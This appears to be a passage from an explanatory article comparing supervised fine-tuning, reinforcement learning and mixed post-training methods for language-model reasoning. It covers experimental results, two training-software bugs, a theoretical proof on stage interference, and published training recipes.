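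On GSM8K's grade-school problems, RL raised the accuracy of a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL and beat SFT alone. RL used only the final answers, so the model reached this level without training on the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data.

Bansal and colleagues report an exception between 4 and 10 billion tokens, where some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The published scores for these checkpoints come from the runs that worked, so they are higher than a developer should expect.

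RL alone was also less effective on MATH, whose competition problems are harder. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They trained a model with four times as many parameters on the same text. It started from a higher score, but RL didn't improve it by more.
- They gave the small model 10 billion additional tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. RL then improved it much more and matched SFT.

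Using more rollouts did not change the final result. Extra sampling can find a rare correct answer sooner, but the pretraining text mattered more in these experiments.

The GSM8K result depended on how many worked solutions the SFT model saw. In the main comparison, it saw one per problem. When it saw all of the roughly 23 available per problem, SFT followed by RL had the highest single-attempt accuracy, and SFT alone did best over 8 or 32 attempts. RL alone therefore compared best with the other methods when worked solutions were scarce.

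SFT lowered performance outside mathematics. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 4 to 8 points, whether SFT used one solution or many, while RL left these scores almost unchanged. This is a good reason to keep SFT short or to mix in general data, but the experiment used only mathematics examples, and a broader SFT dataset might do less harm.

Bansal and colleagues also address whether RL teaches a model anything new. Critics argue that it only "sharpens" the model, so that it more often gives answers it could already find. Sharpening raises accuracy on one attempt without raising pass@32. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, RL after SFT had this effect, and pass@32 fell slightly. RL applied directly to the base model raised both measures.

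They conclude that SFT, rather than RL, constrains exploration. But SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially before RL began, and from 10 billion tokens onward, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. Another reading is that RL had less to add because SFT had already added much of the range that RL would otherwise have found.

They then used both signals at once. At each step, one optimizer computes an update from RL, another computes one from SFT, and the model's weights change by the average of the two. This gave the best pass@32 of any method with one solution per problem and preserved general abilities. However, accuracy on a single attempt, which matters more to a user who asks once, was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

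### Two bugs that made SFT look worse

Many other researchers have tried to combine the two signals in one stage, and several claimed to beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) showed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these comparisons relied on SFT baselines that were faulty because of two bugs in widely used training software.

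The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many processors. To save memory, software often splits a batch into parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient from the first part, so if a batch had eight parts, the model learned from only one. The program produced no error, and the model still improved, so the fault was easy to miss.

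The other bug gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.1. The faulty code would average the two averages and get 1.5, so each token in the shorter part would count nine times as much as each token in the longer part.

Fixing both bugs raised the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0 on six benchmarks. The DeepSpeed fix alone raised it to 53.4. The SFT baseline for SRFT, a competing method, had a different problem. Its learning rate was ten times lower than the others, and this and other differences lowered its score by about 5.5 points.

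Limozin and colleagues then compared correctly trained models with five mixed methods. All used about 46,000 mathematics problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 62.5 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

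SFT followed by RL clearly beat SRFT, which mixes the two stages, in mathematics, but SRFT still scored higher on the science and general-knowledge tests. So the usual order is at least competitive, and mixing the stages does not generally beat it.

The Llama runs suggest why separate stages can work better. After SFT, the model began RL earning about 60% of the available reward. Two methods that mix SFT and RL, which Limozin and colleagues retrained, started near zero and never passed 30%. Both methods included expert solutions from the start, but most of the model's own answers still earned no reward.

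Formatting was part of the problem. Earlier researchers had used a simpler prompt for Llama because it supposedly couldn't follow the full one, but after correct SFT it followed the full prompt without trouble. Three of the mixed methods' Llama scores come from papers that used the simpler prompt, so the comparison behind the 22-point gap isn't perfectly controlled, though the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

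A supervised start can also reduce computation. With a higher learning rate, 50 steps of RL after SFT reached 55.6 in mathematics, compared with 57.0 after the standard 500 steps. Including SFT, the shorter run used 55% as much computation as LUFFY and 41% as much as ReLIFT, both mixed methods. These figures exclude the computation needed to generate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which all the methods used.

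### Do these results conflict?

Bansal and colleagues want to expand the use of RL, while Limozin and colleagues defend the standard pipeline. The two groups tested different alternatives, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 and 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
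| Main tests | GSM8K and MATH | Six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME |
| Supervised examples | One or about 23 solutions per problem | Long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Alternative to SFT, then RL | RL alone | SFT and RL mixed in one stage |

The main experiments by Limozin and colleagues include no run with RL alone, so they can't refute the finding that RL alone matches the full pipeline on GSM8K. Success on GSM8K's grade-school problems also doesn't show that a base model could do without SFT on the harder AIME problems.

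The two studies largely agree where their conditions are most similar. Bansal and colleagues found that RL alone became less competitive as problems got harder or worked solutions became more plentiful. Limozin and colleagues used hard problems and excellent solutions, conditions that favor SFT. The puzzle results from Zhang and colleagues also fit this pattern, because the base models rarely solved the puzzles and the SFT examples came from a capable model.

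Studies disagree about whether a higher SFT score leads to a better model after RL. *Quagmires* and the PEAR experiments found many cases where it didn't, whereas AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, a 2025 project by NVIDIA researchers, reported that stronger SFT models consistently ended up better after large-scale RL. One possible explanation is that a score can rise for different reasons, which the score alone can't distinguish. Adding new and varied problems may give RL more to build on, while training longer on the same uniform examples may raise the score by narrowing the model's answers.

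### A proof that each stage disturbs the other

In January 2026, Niu, Bai and colleagues proved in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that, under certain assumptions, RL after SFT raises the SFT loss, and SFT after RL lowers the reward.

The proof for SFT followed by RL makes four main assumptions. Prompts in both stages come from the same distribution, and rewards are bounded. SFT matches the distribution of the example answers perfectly. RL then finds the policy from which DPO's derivation starts, the exact optimum under a KL penalty, here with the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference. Taking the negative logarithm of that policy's probabilities and averaging over the example answers gives the increase in SFT loss:

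$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT model's answers. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so $C$ can't be negative.

For example, suppose the SFT data contain two answers to a prompt equally often, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0. With $\beta = 1$, RL raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.73, as intended. The SFT loss also rises, from 0.69 to 0.81, because the model no longer reproduces the even split. Under the theorem, this counts as a loss of SFT performance, but it would be a problem only if the developers wanted the original mixture. If both answers earned the same reward, the SFT loss wouldn't change.

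The theorem for the opposite order assumes more: that RL has reached a local maximum, that SFT then moves the policy by at least a minimum distance, and that the reward falls at least in proportion to that distance. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which doesn't hold everywhere. If two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, SFT could shift probability from one to the other without lowering the expected reward.

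Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, using SFT and RL in both orders. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy fell to about 67%, slightly below the original 69%.

These results are a reason not to treat the stages as independent, but they don't favor either order or show that SFT is unnecessary. A later SFT stage also doesn't always undo RL. The one in R1's pipeline used answers from the RL-trained model, and the AIME score was higher after it.

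### The order in published recipes

Most developers who publish their methods still use SFT before reinforcement learning when they build a general assistant or reasoning model. They differ in how much SFT they use and whether they return to it later.

| Model | Before the first RL stage | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Short cold-start SFT | RL, then SFT on a new copy of the base model, then RL |
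| Qwen3, largest models | Cold-start SFT on long reasoning | RL, SFT, RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Broad SFT in several stages | RL on one domain after another |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, then DPO | RL |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | No SFT stage | RL |

Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) recommends keeping the cold start small, in both examples and training steps. The aim is to teach the model basic patterns of reasoning without maximizing its immediate score, which leaves room for RL to improve it. This advice anticipated much of the 2026 work on lightweight SFT. Alibaba instead trained the smaller Qwen3 models mainly by having them imitate the larger ones.

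NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade uses SFT more heavily. Niu and colleagues describe its recipe as broad, multi-stage SFT followed by RL in separate domains. Broad SFT makes sense if the RL stages cover many kinds of task, because the model must be able to produce usable answers for each kind before RL can improve them.

In 2025, the research institute Ai2 trained its main Olmo 3 reasoning models with SFT and DPO before RL, but trained the RL-Zero variants with RL directly from the base model. Ai2 released the RL-Zero models and their data mainly so that researchers could study RL from a base model whose pretraining text is public. Their release is not evidence that Ai2 considers SFT unnecessary for its main models.

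Work on research agents, which search the web over many turns, is more evenly split. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, found that about half of the papers it listed skipped the cold start for simplicity. The others reported steadier early training and faster learning of the required formats. WebSailor's developers, for instance, used a modest cold start for complex web tasks. Their model finished training with much better performance than one trained with RL alone, because early rewards were extremely sparse. The survey describes the best length for a cold start as an open question.

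Some projects add no SFT but start from models that have already had it, so they aren't zero-style training. JustRL (2025) applied a single RL stage to two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason by imitating stronger ones. Mistral trained the larger Magistral model with RL and no reasoning examples, but started from an existing chat model. Training described as "RL only" may therefore rely on a supervised stage that someone else carried out.

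### Demonstrations before post-training begins

Like Qwen2.5, other base models may have seen many demonstrations before any SFT. Developers often add problems with worked solutions, and sometimes instructions and long reasoning, during mid-training, the late phase of pretraining that uses selected text.

If 1% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture were answered questions averaging 500 tokens each, the model would train on two million of them. By comparison, InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.

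*OctoThinker* (2025) tested whether mid-training could make Llama models respond to RL as well as Qwen does. Its developers continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2 base models in two phases:

1. They trained each model on 200 billion tokens, mostly high-quality mathematical text, with a constant learning rate.
2. They then made three versions, each trained on another 20 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. One version saw short worked solutions, one saw long ones and one saw a mixture.

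After this mid-training, RL brought the models close to Qwen's performance. Question-and-answer data helped, particularly with long reasoning, and a small amount of instruction data made that data more effective. But long solutions made some models wordy and their RL training unstable. Like SFT, mid-training can therefore teach a model harmful patterns as well as useful ones.

This supports the suspicion that Llama's weaker results under RL came largely from its pretraining text. It also matches the experiment in which adding 10 billion tokens helped RL more than making the model four times larger did.

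Bansal and colleagues' case for skipping SFT depends partly on such data. Their pretraining mixture was 20% mathematics and included text from FLAN, the collection of instructions and answers that OpenAI compared with its own demonstrations in 2022. The checkpoints still couldn't reliably follow a question-and-answer format, so this pretraining was not equivalent to SFT. But the models had seen answered questions before RL began, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture contains more mathematics than typical web-scale text.

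Ai2 also included instructions and reasoning examples in the mid-training of Olmo 3, the base of its RL-Zero models. Ai2 published the data, so other researchers can count those examples, or remove them and retrain the model. They can't do this with most models whose developers release only the parameters.

Closed laboratories disclose even less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they use RL to train their leading models, but they don't publish the number of supervised examples, the contents of mid-training or the order of every stage. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model's fluent, well-formatted answers whether it learned to write that way in SFT, mid-training or RL. The published recipes may not reflect how the most capable models are trained.
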